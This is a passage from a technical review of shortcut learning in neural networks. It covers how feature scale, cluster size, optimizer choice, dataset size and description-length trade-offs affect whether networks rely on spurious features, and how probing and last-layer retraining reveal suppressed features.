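The argument also doesn't imply that nonlinear networks must be biased, because a large enough ReLU network can absorb a change of scale in its first layer in the same way. With nonlinear networks, however, many functions can fit the training examples about equally well, and the scale of the features can influence which one gradient descent reaches.

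### It is biased on the way

Before training finishes, a linear model can be strongly biased. Take two uncorrelated features of equal variance, one amplified by 4 and the other by 1. Under gradient descent on squared error, from weights of zero, the fraction of a feature's final weight that the model has learned by time t is

1 − e^(−α²·t)

where t is measured in units that absorb the learning rate and the variance. The amplified feature reaches 99% when 16t = 4.6, or at t = 0.29. By then the other feature is only about 25% learned, and it needs 16 times as long to reach 99% itself.

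The gap widens quickly as the ratio grows because the amplification is squared. At a ratio of 32, the smaller feature is less than 0.5% learned when the larger one reaches 99%, and it takes 1,024 times as long to reach 99% itself.

The features in Hermann and colleagues' data are correlated, so early in training the weight on the larger feature, the shortcut, also captures some of the predictive value of the smaller core feature. Suppose both features have a predictivity of 0.9 and their noise has a correlation of 0.6. A linear model that has learned only the shortcut gives it a weight of about 0.49, measured in the feature's original units. As the model slowly learns the core feature, the shortcut's weight falls to 0.26 and the core feature's weight rises to the same value. The model's shortcut bias is close to 1 when it has learned only the shortcut, and falls to zero by the end.

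Anyone who measures bias in a linear model therefore has to say at what point in training they measured it. Some of the bias in the real linear networks may reflect unfinished training.

Adding a layer to a linear network makes the order of learning more pronounced. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) sets out the theory for two-layer linear networks that start with small weights. Gradient descent learns the patterns that link inputs to outputs one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Before it learns each one, the loss stays nearly flat for a time inversely proportional to that pattern's strength.

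This order depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, as well as on the linear network. The optimizer Muon makes each update about equally large in all the directions it affects. In the simplified version that Dragutinović and colleagues analyze, all patterns grow at the same speed, and the weaker ones finish first because they have less to grow. A linear model trained this way wouldn't go through the same long period of using only the strongest feature.

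Dragutinović and colleagues also compared the optimizers on a nonlinear task. They trained a convolutional network on images of handwritten digits, each with an extra pixel whose position indicated the correct digit, then tested it on images where the pixel indicated a different digit. When trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small batch of examples, the network's final answers matched the handwritten digit more often than the one the pixel indicated. When it was trained on the same images with Muon, its answers matched the pixel's digit more often.

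When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was bright enough, Muon did better, presumably because the pixel was then the stronger pattern and SGD learned it first. Whether an optimizer that favors strong features helps or hurts therefore depends on whether the core feature or the shortcut is stronger. Availability thus depends on the optimizer as well as on the network and its input.

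### Large and small clusters

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* seems to contradict the claim that trained linear networks are unbiased. In its analysis, shortcuts dominate a linear network's output even after training converges.

The paper models the training data as a set of clusters. The large clusters contain the examples that fit the shortcut, such as waterbirds on water, and the small ones contain the exceptions. Each cluster k has a share π_k of the data, a center μ_k and noise of variance σ_k² in every direction. V is the average noise variance, weighted by the clusters' shares.

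Proposition 3.1 gives the eigenvalues of the linear kernel. In the simplest case, where the centers are all perpendicular to each other, the eigenvalue for the direction of cluster k is

λ_k = V + π_k·|μ_k|²

Larger clusters therefore have larger eigenvalues, and the network learns their directions faster. Directions unrelated to any center have eigenvalue V. They are missing from Theorem 1 because it assumes the noise is close to zero.

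Proposition 3.2 gives the weights after training on squared error. Apart from a sign that depends on the cluster's label, the weight for direction k is

w_k = π_k·|μ_k| / (V + π_k·|μ_k|²)

Suppose two large clusters hold 45% of the data each and two small ones hold 5% each. All the centers have length 1, and the noise variance is 0.1. The eigenvalues are then 0.55 and 0.15, and the final weights are about 0.82 for the large clusters and 0.33 for the small ones. The network responds less to the small clusters however long it trains. If the noise variance were 0.0001, both weights would be almost exactly 1, and cluster size would no longer matter.

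The paper found the same pattern in a two-layer ReLU network that classified four clusters of points on a plane. When the clusters were tight, changing their sizes did not move the decision boundary. When they were spread out, the boundary tilted in favor of the larger clusters. The paper therefore describes the small-noise assumption as risky for real data, and notes that images in Waterbirds and Colored MNIST are widely scattered within their clusters.

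These results are compatible with an unbiased linear network, because the two analyses change different things. A cluster's size is part of the training data's statistics. When 90% of the examples fit the shortcut, a linear model that minimizes average error should give more weight to the directions that serve those examples. According to the paper, its weights come from the optimal linear function for the training distribution. They reflect how predictive the features are, within the limits of a linear function, rather than a preference for features that are easy to extract.

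Hermann and colleagues amplify a feature by multiplying both its class mean and its noise, whereas in the cluster model a center can move farther out while the noise stays the same. For a single feature whose class means are one standard deviation from zero, the sign gives the correct class 84% of the time. Doubling the means without the noise raises this to 98%, while doubling both leaves it at 84%. Moving a center in the cluster model therefore changes both availability and predictivity. If the noise grew in proportion, the feature's weight would shrink by the same factor, and no decision would change.

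A related limitation listed in the paper is that a longer center raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight, so how fast a feature is learned doesn't reliably indicate its final influence. The problem is smaller than it appears, because the smaller weight multiplies a larger input. The output at the cluster's center, w_k·|μ_k|, always increases with the center's length.

The paper uses its model to test a rival explanation for shortcuts, that networks trained with cross-entropy loss tend to maximize the margin, or distance, between examples and the decision boundary. A penalty on large outputs counteracts that tendency. Corollary 3.3 shows that as the penalty grows, the relative weights approach those from squared error, so the large clusters still dominate. On Colored MNIST, a two-layer ReLU network reached about 92% accuracy with cross-entropy, squared error or the penalty, compared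 with more than 98% on the original digits. Margin maximization therefore can't be the only cause. But since squared error already favors large clusters for statistical reasons, the corollary doesn't show what would happen if the features differed only in availability.

### When the hidden features change

All of the NTK results assume a fixed kernel, so the network never learns new internal features. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also derives a preference for simple features from a fixed kernel, and it assumes that the core and shortcut features use separate parameters. This lets the paper analyze separately how each is learned, but it rules out competition between them for the same hidden units.

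*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* allows the kernel to change. It treats each training example as a player with two strategies: pushing the network toward the core feature or toward the shortcut. Each example becomes more likely to choose whichever strategy reduces its own loss more. The paper concludes that gradient descent on the whole training set favors the shortcut, while SGD favors the core feature because the randomness of small batches can move the network out of the shortcut strategy.

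The paper's experiments on Colored MNIST fit this picture. The network learned color first, and the digit became dominant later. Smaller batches reduced shortcut bias, and adding noise to the images increased it. However, the theory assumes that the network already contains separate groups of units for the two features, that each example has exactly two strategies of equal strength, and that the core feature is always correct. The experiments are therefore better evidence that batch size affects shortcut bias than that the game explains this effect.

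*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a two-layer ReLU network without fixing the kernel or assuming separate groups of units. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is positive if the first two numbers differ, which is the XOR rule. The third number is the shortcut and matches the label with probability 1 − λ, where λ is now the share of exceptions. The remaining numbers are random. The XOR rule always gives the correct label, so an optimal classifier would ignore the shortcut. Since all the numbers have the same size, any preference for the shortcut must come from its simplicity.

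Very early in learning, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. The two weights then reinforce each other, and the shortcut's weight grows exponentially. The weights on the XOR bits can't start growing this way, because neither bit on its own is correlated with the label.

In the last phase, the network is already confident about the examples that fit the shortcut, so the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) produces almost no gradient for them. The exceptions are too rare to make up for this. The shortcut keeps growing slowly while the XOR remains suppressed. This resembles gradient starvation, another proposed cause of shortcut learning, in which one feature reduces the loss so far that others receive little gradient.

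LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on exceptions. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the XOR if the shortcut were absent, so a lack of data does not fully explain the failure.

The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink toward zero faster than 1/log d. In the limit, the shortcut is almost as predictive as the XOR, so the theorem doesn't show that simplicity can outweigh a large difference in predictivity. The proof also uses very large batches, which mostly average out the randomness of SGD, so it doesn't directly conflict with the game-theory paper's claim that small batches favor the core feature.

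The network learns the features in an order that agrees with a broader finding about training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review evidence that networks first learn differences between the classes' averages, then differences in how inputs vary together, and then more complex statistics. LaBonte and Muthukumar's shortcut changes the class averages, while the XOR changes only how two inputs vary together. Other research finds that networks learn functions that vary gradually before functions that vary rapidly. Biderman and colleagues note that neither finding is a straightforward generalization of the other, and that no theory yet unites them.

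Preliminary evidence from LaBonte and Muthukumar suggests that if the share of exceptions instead stays constant as d grows, the network eventually learns the XOR without forgetting the shortcut, and its hidden units divide into separate groups for the two features. So with enough exceptions and training, a nonlinear network may lose much of its early preference, as a linear one does.

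## How the amount of training data shifts the balance

Each exception to a shortcut is evidence against relying on it, and larger datasets contain more exceptions. Marty and colleagues use this to predict when a network will switch from one feature to another. They model the network as compressing its training labels by learning the rule that gives the shortest complete description of them.

### Two costs

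As in description-length probing, a sender transmits labels to a receiver who already has the inputs. Here the sender first describes a rule for predicting the labels of N examples, then sends whatever the receiver needs to correct the rule's errors. The expected number of bits is

total cost = L(p) + N·D(p) + N·H

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule p. D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example needed to encode the labels using p instead of their true probabilities. H is the uncertainty that remains even with the true probabilities. Because H is the same for every rule, the best rule is the one with the lowest L(p) + N·D(p), where N is the number of training examples. As the dataset grows, L(p) stays fixed and N·D(p) increases.

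For example, suppose a shortcut rule costs 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.30 bits per example, while a core rule costs 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05. With 1,000 examples, the shortcut rule's total is 400 bits and the core rule's is 1,050. With 10,000 examples, the totals are 3,100 and 1,500. They are equal when

N = (1,000 − 100) / (0.30 − 0.05) = 3,600

The waste depends on the feature's predictivity. If the inputs fully determine the label, a yes-or-no feature that is right with probability q wastes −q·log₂ q − (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q) bits per example. A waste of 0.30 bits therefore corresponds to a predictivity of about 94.7%, close to that of the background in Waterbirds, and a waste of 0.05 bits to about 99.4%.

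The crossover comes later if the shortcut predicts better or the core rule is harder to describe:

| Change to the example | Examples needed before the core rule is cheaper |
|---|---|
| None | 3,600 |
| Shortcut wastes 0.15 bits (predictivity about 97.8%) | 9,000 |
| Shortcut wastes 0.10 bits (predictivity about 98.7%) | 18,000 |
| Core rule costs 2,000 bits | 7,600 |
| Core rule costs 400 bits, perhaps after pretraining | 1,200 |

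The account predicts that more training data won't make a network switch from a shortcut to the core rule if the shortcut is easier to learn and at least as predictive. This fits the results of Shah and colleagues, whose networks ignored a photograph because a handwritten digit predicted the class just as well.

With very little data, even the shortcut may not be worth describing. Random guessing needs no description and uses one bit per example, so in this case the shortcut rule uses fewer bits in total only after about 143 examples. Marty and colleagues regard memorizing the labels as the rational choice when there are too few examples to justify any structured rule.

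### When more data favors the wrong rule

More data can also lead a network away from the core feature. Training data often come from several environments, such as different hospitals, in which the same feature relates to the label in different ways. A rule that identifies an example's environment and applies the pattern found there may predict the training labels better than the core feature does. Marty and colleagues write the best such rule as

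p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, e)·p(e|x)

The sum is over the environments e. This rule can fail in a new environment, and its description may be long because it has to include the cues that identify each environment.

Suppose an environment rule takes 6,000 bits to encode and wastes only 0.01 bits per example. Its total falls below the core rule's at 5,000/0.04 = 125,000 examples, so the core rule has the lowest total only between 3,600 and 125,000 examples. If the environment rule took only 1,100 bits to encode, the learner would switch to it directly from the shortcut at about 3,450 examples and never use the core rule.

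Above the upper limit, the network relies on the wrong feature because that feature predicts the training labels better. Below it, the environment cues' low availability keeps the network from relying on them. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes make a network more robust. This applies only when some other rule predicts better than the core feature, so there is no upper limit if the core feature always gives the right label.

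### The test on colored digits

Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on a modified Colored MNIST. The task is still to tell digits below 5 from the rest, but each image belongs to one of two environments. In the first, images labeled "below 5" are green and the rest are red. In the second, the colors are reversed. Some versions of the dataset also have a watermark, a pattern of 32 pixels down the right edge of the image. Each environment has its own bank of random watermark patterns, so a network that has memorized them can identify the environment. The watermark and the color together give the label, though the watermark alone does not.

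In the first of two main scenarios, the digit competes with an easy shortcut, and in the second it competes with a complex environment cue. The features were right this often:

| Scenario | Digit | Color alone | Watermark and color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit against color | 100% | 75% | No watermark |
| Digit against watermark | 85% | 50% | 100% |

In the second scenario, each environment had 50 patterns, so a network had to memorize 100 of them to use the watermark fully.

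For L(p), Marty and colleagues used the measure described earlier, the excess loss of fresh networks while they learn a single feature. They also considered partly learned rules. For example, a network trained on only a few hundred digits may recognize some crude shapes. This partial rule has a lower L(p) than full digit recognition but makes more errors. For each dataset size, they found the full or partial rule with the lowest total cost. The predicted switch is the size at which the lowest-cost rule starts to use a different feature.

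They then trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on images with all the features present. To measure how much a network relied on each feature, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and recorded how much accuracy fell. The observed switch was the dataset size at which shuffling one feature began to lower accuracy more than shuffling the other. They also tested each network on images in which only one feature predicted the label.

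In the first scenario, the networks relied on color when they had little data and on the digit when they had more. In the second scenario, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, and with more data the networks relied on the watermark. Marty and colleagues repeated the comparison with different levels of noise and different numbers of watermark patterns. The predicted switches were close to the observed ones, with a correlation of 0.976.

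The switches also moved in the predicted directions. Networks gave up color sooner when it was noisier, and gave up the digit sooner when more labels contradicted it. More watermark patterns delayed the switch to the watermark. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction for this last effect, but the formula and the main text agree that a harder feature delays the switch.)

The real networks switched between features more gradually than predicted. Around a switch, they could use both features, whereas Marty and colleagues had considered only rules that use separate sets of features. This simplification matters more for natural data, where many features are partly predictive and a network may never rely mainly on one.

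### What the prediction adds

The account predicts that a network can keep using a shortcut even when it has enough data to learn the core feature. In the worked example, suppose a network guesses until it discovers a rule and then applies that rule fully. Trained on the core feature alone, it would discover the core rule after about 1,050 examples and would then predict better than the shortcut rule. Trained on both features, it would keep using the shortcut until 3,600 examples. Between those two points, having the shortcut available makes the network less accurate, because the shortcut is easier.

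A simpler prediction is that the network switches as soon as the core rule, learned alone, would do better. Marty and colleagues don't compare their account with this one. Under both, the switch would come later for a harder feature, so a high correlation between predicted and observed sizes is weak evidence for one over the other. How closely the sizes match is better evidence, but a direct comparison would still be useful.

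The account also suggests a different reading of earlier experiments that seemed to show a fixed preference for simple features. In the description of their code, Marty and colleagues call simplicity bias a "data-dependent preference". For example, Shah and colleagues' data had 49 perfect but complicated features and a simple noisy feature that was decisive for 90% of the 40,000 examples and useless for the rest. Relying on the simple feature would therefore take about 0.1 bits more per example than relying on a perfect one, or 4,000 bits in all. The account predicts that networks will rely on the simple feature if a complicated rule takes at least 4,000 more bits to learn. A learner would use about that many bits if it made no progress on its first 4,000 examples, which seems plausible for such complicated features. Shah and colleagues didn't measure how many bits the complicated rules take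 to learn, but if the account is right, enough additional data would have reversed the preference.

### Whether training resembles compression

The account can't treat a network as a perfect compressor. In the experiment with 256 strings, the linear feature had a predictivity of 0.8 and the XOR had a predictivity of 0.9, so using the linear feature would take about 65 more bits over the whole dataset. Specifying which of the 120 possible pairs of bits mattered for the XOR would take only about 7 bits, plus a little more to state the rule. A perfect compressor would probably have used the XOR, but the network relied more on the linear feature. L(p) therefore has to be the description length for a particular learner, as Marty and colleagues acknowledge, rather than the shortest possible description length.

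Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, found a much larger gap between trained networks and good compressors. They built a transformer by hand that computes whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. By their measure, its weights took about 870 bits to describe, and it was always right, even on sequences unlike those in the training data. They then trained a transformer from random weights to minimize the description length directly. It fit the training data perfectly, but its weights took about 2.8 million bits to describe, and it was right on only 60.4% of the unfamiliar sequences. Gradient descent can therefore fail to find a short rule even when the training objective rewards short descriptions.

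Ordinary training doesn't explicitly reward short descriptions. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) explains that minimizing description length means adding a penalty for the network's complexity to the usual loss. Any preference for simple rules in ordinary training must therefore have another source, possibly the way solutions are arranged among the possible weights. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) shows that a group of similar networks has a shorter description if it fills a larger region of weight space, other things being equal. If gradient descent is more likely to end in large regions, it will tend to favor short descriptions, though not necessarily the shortest.

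It is also unclear how well Marty and colleagues' measure captures the length of a rule. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that the code behind the measure encodes only labels, not the network's weights. They prove that the excess bits still put an upper limit on the average description length of the trained weights, but only when the network fits its training labels almost perfectly. A network that uses only the digit in the second scenario doesn't fit them that closely, because 15% of the labels contradict the digit.

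The forecast of which feature a network will use doesn't depend on this proof, and it could be useful even if L(p) measures learning effort rather than a length.

### More examples or more training

In Marty and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on larger datasets also got more weight updates. With batches of 64 images, one pass through 640 images makes 10 updates, and one pass through 64,000 makes 1,000. Training stopped after three passes without enough improvement. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found that transformers can move through several distinct strategies during training, with the loss almost flat in between. If small image networks also plateau like this, the stopping rule could end training before a network learns the harder feature, especially on a small dataset.

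In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained image networks on random subsets of Waterbirds, making more passes through the smaller subsets to keep the number of updates constant. Average accuracy stayed high even with very small subsets, but accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background fell substantially. This suggests that the amount of data matters separately from the amount of training. However, a network trained on fewer images will also recognize birds less well, so heavier use of the background may be partly justified.

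The choice of examples also mattered. With 40% of the Waterbirds training images, accuracy on the worst combination was 58.2% for a random subset and 83.3% for one that balanced the four combinations as far as the available images allowed. Under the compression account, balancing increases the number of bits wasted by relying on the background, without adding examples. Of the ten datasets that Dharmasiri and colleagues tested at this size, balancing improved the worst accuracy on seven and reduced it on three.

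LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem is another reason to separate the number of examples from training time. In one version, the network trains on far more examples than are known to be enough to learn the XOR on its own, yet it still relies on the shortcut, so the number of examples alone can't explain the result. The extra examples come in larger batches, so they don't add updates, and very small starting weights probably slow the learning of the XOR further.

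LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyzed a simplified case with one hidden unit, in which a constant share λ of the examples are exceptions to the shortcut. Once the shortcut has stopped growing, the XOR grows at a rate of

R = 2λ(1 − λ)·ln((1 − λ)/λ)

The rate is about 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, so the XOR takes more than four times as long to overtake the shortcut with 1% exceptions. As in the compression account, a more predictive shortcut lasts longer, but here the delay is measured in training time.

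*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trade-off that also depends on training time. In one of its tasks, a transformer predicts the next ball drawn from an urn, and the training data come from a fixed set of urns. The transformer can use a simple strategy, estimating the urn's contents from the balls drawn so far, or a more complex one, memorizing the training urns and inferring which one is in use. Memorization gives better predictions in training but doesn't generalize to new urns. For intermediate numbers of training urns, the transformers used the simple strategy first and later switched to memorization, much as Marty and colleagues' networks switched from the digit to the watermark.

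In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the evidence for the more accurate strategy grows as N^(1−α), where N is the number of training steps and α is a constant fitted to the networks' behavior. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty would quadruple the training needed for a switch, whereas in Marty and colleagues' formula, doubling the difference in complexity between the rules doubles the number of examples needed. Wurgaft and colleagues' fitted penalty was smaller for wider networks, so a crossover measured on one network may not apply to a wider one. Their experiments used new sequences at every training step, so they don't separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

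The compression account also omits amplification, which changes how quickly gradient descent learns a rule but not the length of the rule's best description. If networks learn a stronger feature from fewer examples, some of this effect might appear in the rule's measured description length. But a faint feature may need more updates without needing more examples, in which case the measured length would not reflect much of its disadvantage. Marty and colleagues varied the noise in their features and the number of watermark patterns, but not the features' scale, so their experiment does not test whether the forecast holds when the shortcut is bright and the core feature is faint.

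## Ignored in the decision or suppressed in the representation

A network that classifies a gull in a forest as a landbird may have lost the information about the bird in its hidden layers, or that information may have reached the final layer, where the background outweighed it. A conflict test can't distinguish these cases, because the network gives the same wrong answer in both.

### Three ways for a feature to go unused

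The last hidden layer turns each input into a list of activations, and the final layer computes a weighted sum of them. A feature that doesn't affect the answer may be absent from the activations and so impossible to recover from them. It may be present but weak, changing the activations only slightly compared with everything else that changes them. Or it may be clearly present while the final layer gives it no weight.

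To check whether a feature is absent from a layer, researchers train a probe to predict the feature from that layer's activations. They also need a probe on the same layer of the untrained network for comparison. Suppose a probe identifies shape with 60% accuracy on the trained network. Training has made shape easier to decode if the accuracy on the untrained network was 40%, but harder if it was 80%.

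A probe's accuracy doesn't show how strong a feature is. For that, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measure the share of the activations' variance that the feature explains. They predict the activations from the feature, which is the reverse of what a probe does, and compute

R² = 1 − (average of |φ(x) − W·f(x)|²) / (average of |φ(x)|²)

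Here φ(x) is the list of activations for input x, with each unit's average subtracted. f(x) is the feature's value, and W holds the best-fitting regression weights. Suppose a layer has 100 units that vary equally and independently, and one of them always equals the feature. A probe can then decode the feature perfectly, although the feature explains only 1% of the layer's variance.

To test the final layer, researchers freeze the rest of the network and train a new final layer on examples where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If the network then uses the core feature, the hidden layers already represented it.

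The right repair depends on whether the network ignores the feature in its decision or suppresses it in the representation. Replacing the final layer takes little time and few examples, but it can't restore a feature that the hidden layers have lost. Restoring one requires retraining the hidden layers, probably on different data. A weakly represented feature is an intermediate case. At a tenth of the shortcut's scale, it needs ten times the weight to have the same effect on the output, which makes a penalty on squared weights a hundred times as large.

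### Features that fade during training

In untrained image networks, color was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks to classify one of these features while the other two were unrelated to the label. The target feature became easier to decode, unless a probe could already decode it perfectly. The other two usually became harder to decode, though probes still did better than chance.

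Networks sometimes lost information about a feature that predicted the label perfectly, not just about features they had no use for. Hermann and Lampinen again trained the probes on images with uncorrelated features. When color and shape were both perfect predictors, probes decoded color almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet, but shape was harder to decode from two of its layers than before training. When shape and texture were the predictors, AlexNet suppressed texture in its last convolutional layer. ResNet-50 also lost shape information when color predicted the label too. In each pair, the feature that was easier to decode before training was also easier to decode afterward.

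Another experiment made one feature a perfect predictor of the label and varied how often a second feature matched it. Over most of the range, training made the second feature harder to decode by about the same amount. The second feature became slightly easier to decode than in the untrained network only when it matched the first 90% of the time. Predicting the label fairly well was therefore not enough to preserve a feature.

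The results for the 32-bit strings were more extreme. Probes could decode the linear feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but they could decode the XOR reliably only when the network was using it. A probe with a 64-unit hidden layer, trained on 2,048 strings, did only slightly better than a linear probe.

The network kept some information about the XOR's half of the string, because a probe could still read a single input bit with about 80% accuracy. If both bits that define the XOR were this readable and the errors were independent, combining the two readings would give the right XOR 68% of the time.

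"Suppressed" describes what happened to shape better than what happened to the XOR. The image networks lost information about shape that had been easy to read before training. In the untrained string network, a probe could read the linear feature with about 75% accuracy but couldn't read the XOR at all, and the network mostly failed to build the XOR feature during training.

### Replacing the final layer

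In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) give the most direct evidence that networks can represent a core feature without using it in their decisions. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds and tested it on ordinary Waterbirds images and on the same birds against plain gray. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, which is the combination of bird type and background with the lowest accuracy or, for the gray images, the bird type with the lower accuracy.

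| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on gray |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Gray backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The networks in the second and third rows did badly when the background conflicted with the bird, but almost as well as the others when there was no background, so they could evidently recognize the birds. The network in the last row was fine-tuned without any real backgrounds, and it also scored only 75.2% on ordinary images, so poor accuracy on the worst group doesn't always mean that a network has learned to use the background as a predictor.

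Kirichenko and colleagues then took a network trained on the standard version and replaced its final layer with one fitted to a held-out set with equal numbers of all four combinations. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy on the training mix fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected, because the background helps there. In CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair and the shortcut was gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. It rose less, from 65.9% to 74.7%, for a language model judging whether one sentence contradicts another.

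Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same procedure to compare ordinary training with group DRO, a method that minimizes the loss on the worst group. On Waterbirds, group DRO initially scored 90.6% and ordinary training 68.8%. After both networks were given new final layers, group DRO scored 90% and ordinary training 91.1%. Group DRO's advantage apparently came from how its final layer weighted the features, not from hidden layers that represented birds better.

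A gain from retraining isn't always due to balanced data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* reports that worst-group accuracy improves even when the held-out examples are imbalanced in the same way as the training set. The paper's results didn't support one explanation, based on how activations for each class cluster late in training. Another possibility is that the original final layer learned from examples the network had already memorized, so exceptions to the shortcut no longer produced errors to correct. Whatever the cause, the size of the gain is an imperfect measure of how badly the original layer weighted the shortcut.

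### Why some core features survive

These results seem to conflict with Hermann and Lampinen's, but part of the difference comes from what each study tested. Hermann and Lampinen tested whether a feature was harder to read than before training, while Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether it was readable enough to classify well. Training could make shape harder to read and still leave it readable enough to use.

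Pretraining explains much of the rest, at least for Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fitted only a new final layer to balanced data. It scored 88.2% on the worst group, compared with 92.9% when they first fine-tuned the hidden layers on Waterbirds. A larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the same bird species, scored 94% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it. Networks that started from random weights did much worse. The successful repair on Waterbirds is therefore mostly evidence that fine-tuning doesn't destroy the bird features a network already has, and only weak evidence that a network will learn such features when the background predicts most of the labels.

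Fine-tuning had a larger effect on the other image sets. It consistently made the core feature easier to read in CelebA and in satellite photographs. In CelebA, it also made gender harder to read in many networks, even though gender helped predict hair color. This resembles Hermann and Lampinen's finding that a predictive feature can become harder to read, but here that feature was the shortcut.

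Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because Kirichenko and colleagues also recovered core features from networks that started from random weights. They used stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top as the shortcut. The core feature below was a digit from a harder pair, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the top digit always matched the label in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group in all three versions. A linear probe could still classify the lower half with high accuracy when it showed digits or clothes, but did less well with cars and trucks. When 1% of the training pictures broke the pattern, the probe came close to the best achievable accuracy in all three.

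They also tested the networks with the top half blacked out, but this is a less reliable way to find out what a network represents. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network that uses only the top half may classify a black top half as a 1. The probe avoids this problem because it uses activations from complete pictures.

So exceptions to the shortcut seem to help a network learn the core feature, presumably because the shortcut can't reduce the loss on them. But they aren't always enough. Hermann and Lampinen's strings included many exceptions, and the XOR still became unreadable as the linear feature became more predictive. Their network had only 256 examples, and partly learning the XOR did not help it. A core feature therefore seems most likely to be missing when the network has no relevant pretraining, there are few or no exceptions, and the feature is hard to learn from the available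 data.

The pairing of digits with cars and trucks meets these conditions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) returned to it by training small fully connected networks in successive rounds, each time blocking the directions in the weights that earlier networks had relied on most. In the early rounds, swapping the digits reversed nearly all the answers, and swapping the vehicles made almost no difference. Later networks depended heavily on the vehicles.

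A linear probe on the middle layers distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for those from late rounds. Yunis gives no figure for an untrained network, and random layers might do as well, so the early result doesn't establish that those networks had learned something about vehicles and ignored it. Yunis also warns that both figures are probably too high because the probe was nearly as large as the original network. The late figure has an uncertainty of 3.9 points, almost as large as the 4.2-point difference between early and late networks. The swap tests are much stronger evidence than the probes that the networks changed.

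### Shortcuts that stay readable after debiasing

The same question arises for the shortcut when a network stops relying on it. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue that the answer depends on whether the shortcut is also part of the core feature. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One shortcut was a pair of exclamation marks that they added mostly to examples of one class. The marks are irrelevant because removing them never changes the right answer.

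The other shortcut was lexical overlap, the share of words in the second sentence that also appear in the first. Unlike with the first shortcut, changing the shared words often changes the right answer. "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the doctor, but not that the teacher paid the doctor. Joshi and colleagues call such a feature necessary. It isn't sufficient, because the same words in another order can mean something else.

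They compared ordinary training with three methods of reducing reliance on a shortcut. To measure how easily a probe could read each shortcut afterward, they used compression, which is the cost of sending the labels without a probe divided by the code length with one. Higher values mean easier extraction. (In the earlier example with 1,000 labels, the easy feature has a compression of 5.3 and the hard one 1.8.)

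| Training method | Lexical overlap | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced subsampling | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

Lexical overlap was at least as easy to extract after each of the three methods as before. Joshi and colleagues explain that a network still needs the overlap to work out how the sentences relate, and that a probe can recover it from the more complex features the network builds. They conclude that the exclamation marks became harder to extract, but this is clearly true only for subsampling. Even after subsampling, a probe detected the marks with 97.7% accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the change.

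A simpler experiment supports the explanation. Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of symbols and varied how strongly one symbol correlated with the label. The symbol became harder to extract as the correlation weakened if it didn't affect the right answer, but it stayed easy to extract even with no correlation if it was part of an XOR that determined the answer.

Debiasing may therefore have worked even if a classifier can still read the shortcut from the representation, and erasing the shortcut can lower accuracy. Joshi and colleagues repeatedly removed the directions from which a linear classifier could read a shortcut. Accuracy on the hardest group of sentence pairs fell sharply once they had largely removed information about lexical overlap, but removing information about exclamation marks had little effect.

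### Two features used equally but represented unequally

In the experiments described so far, an easy feature and a harder one competed to predict the same label. Lampinen and colleagues removed the competition by giving a network a separate output for each feature. The input was 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was the parity of four others. The two features were statistically independent, and the trained network predicted both with perfect accuracy on new inputs.

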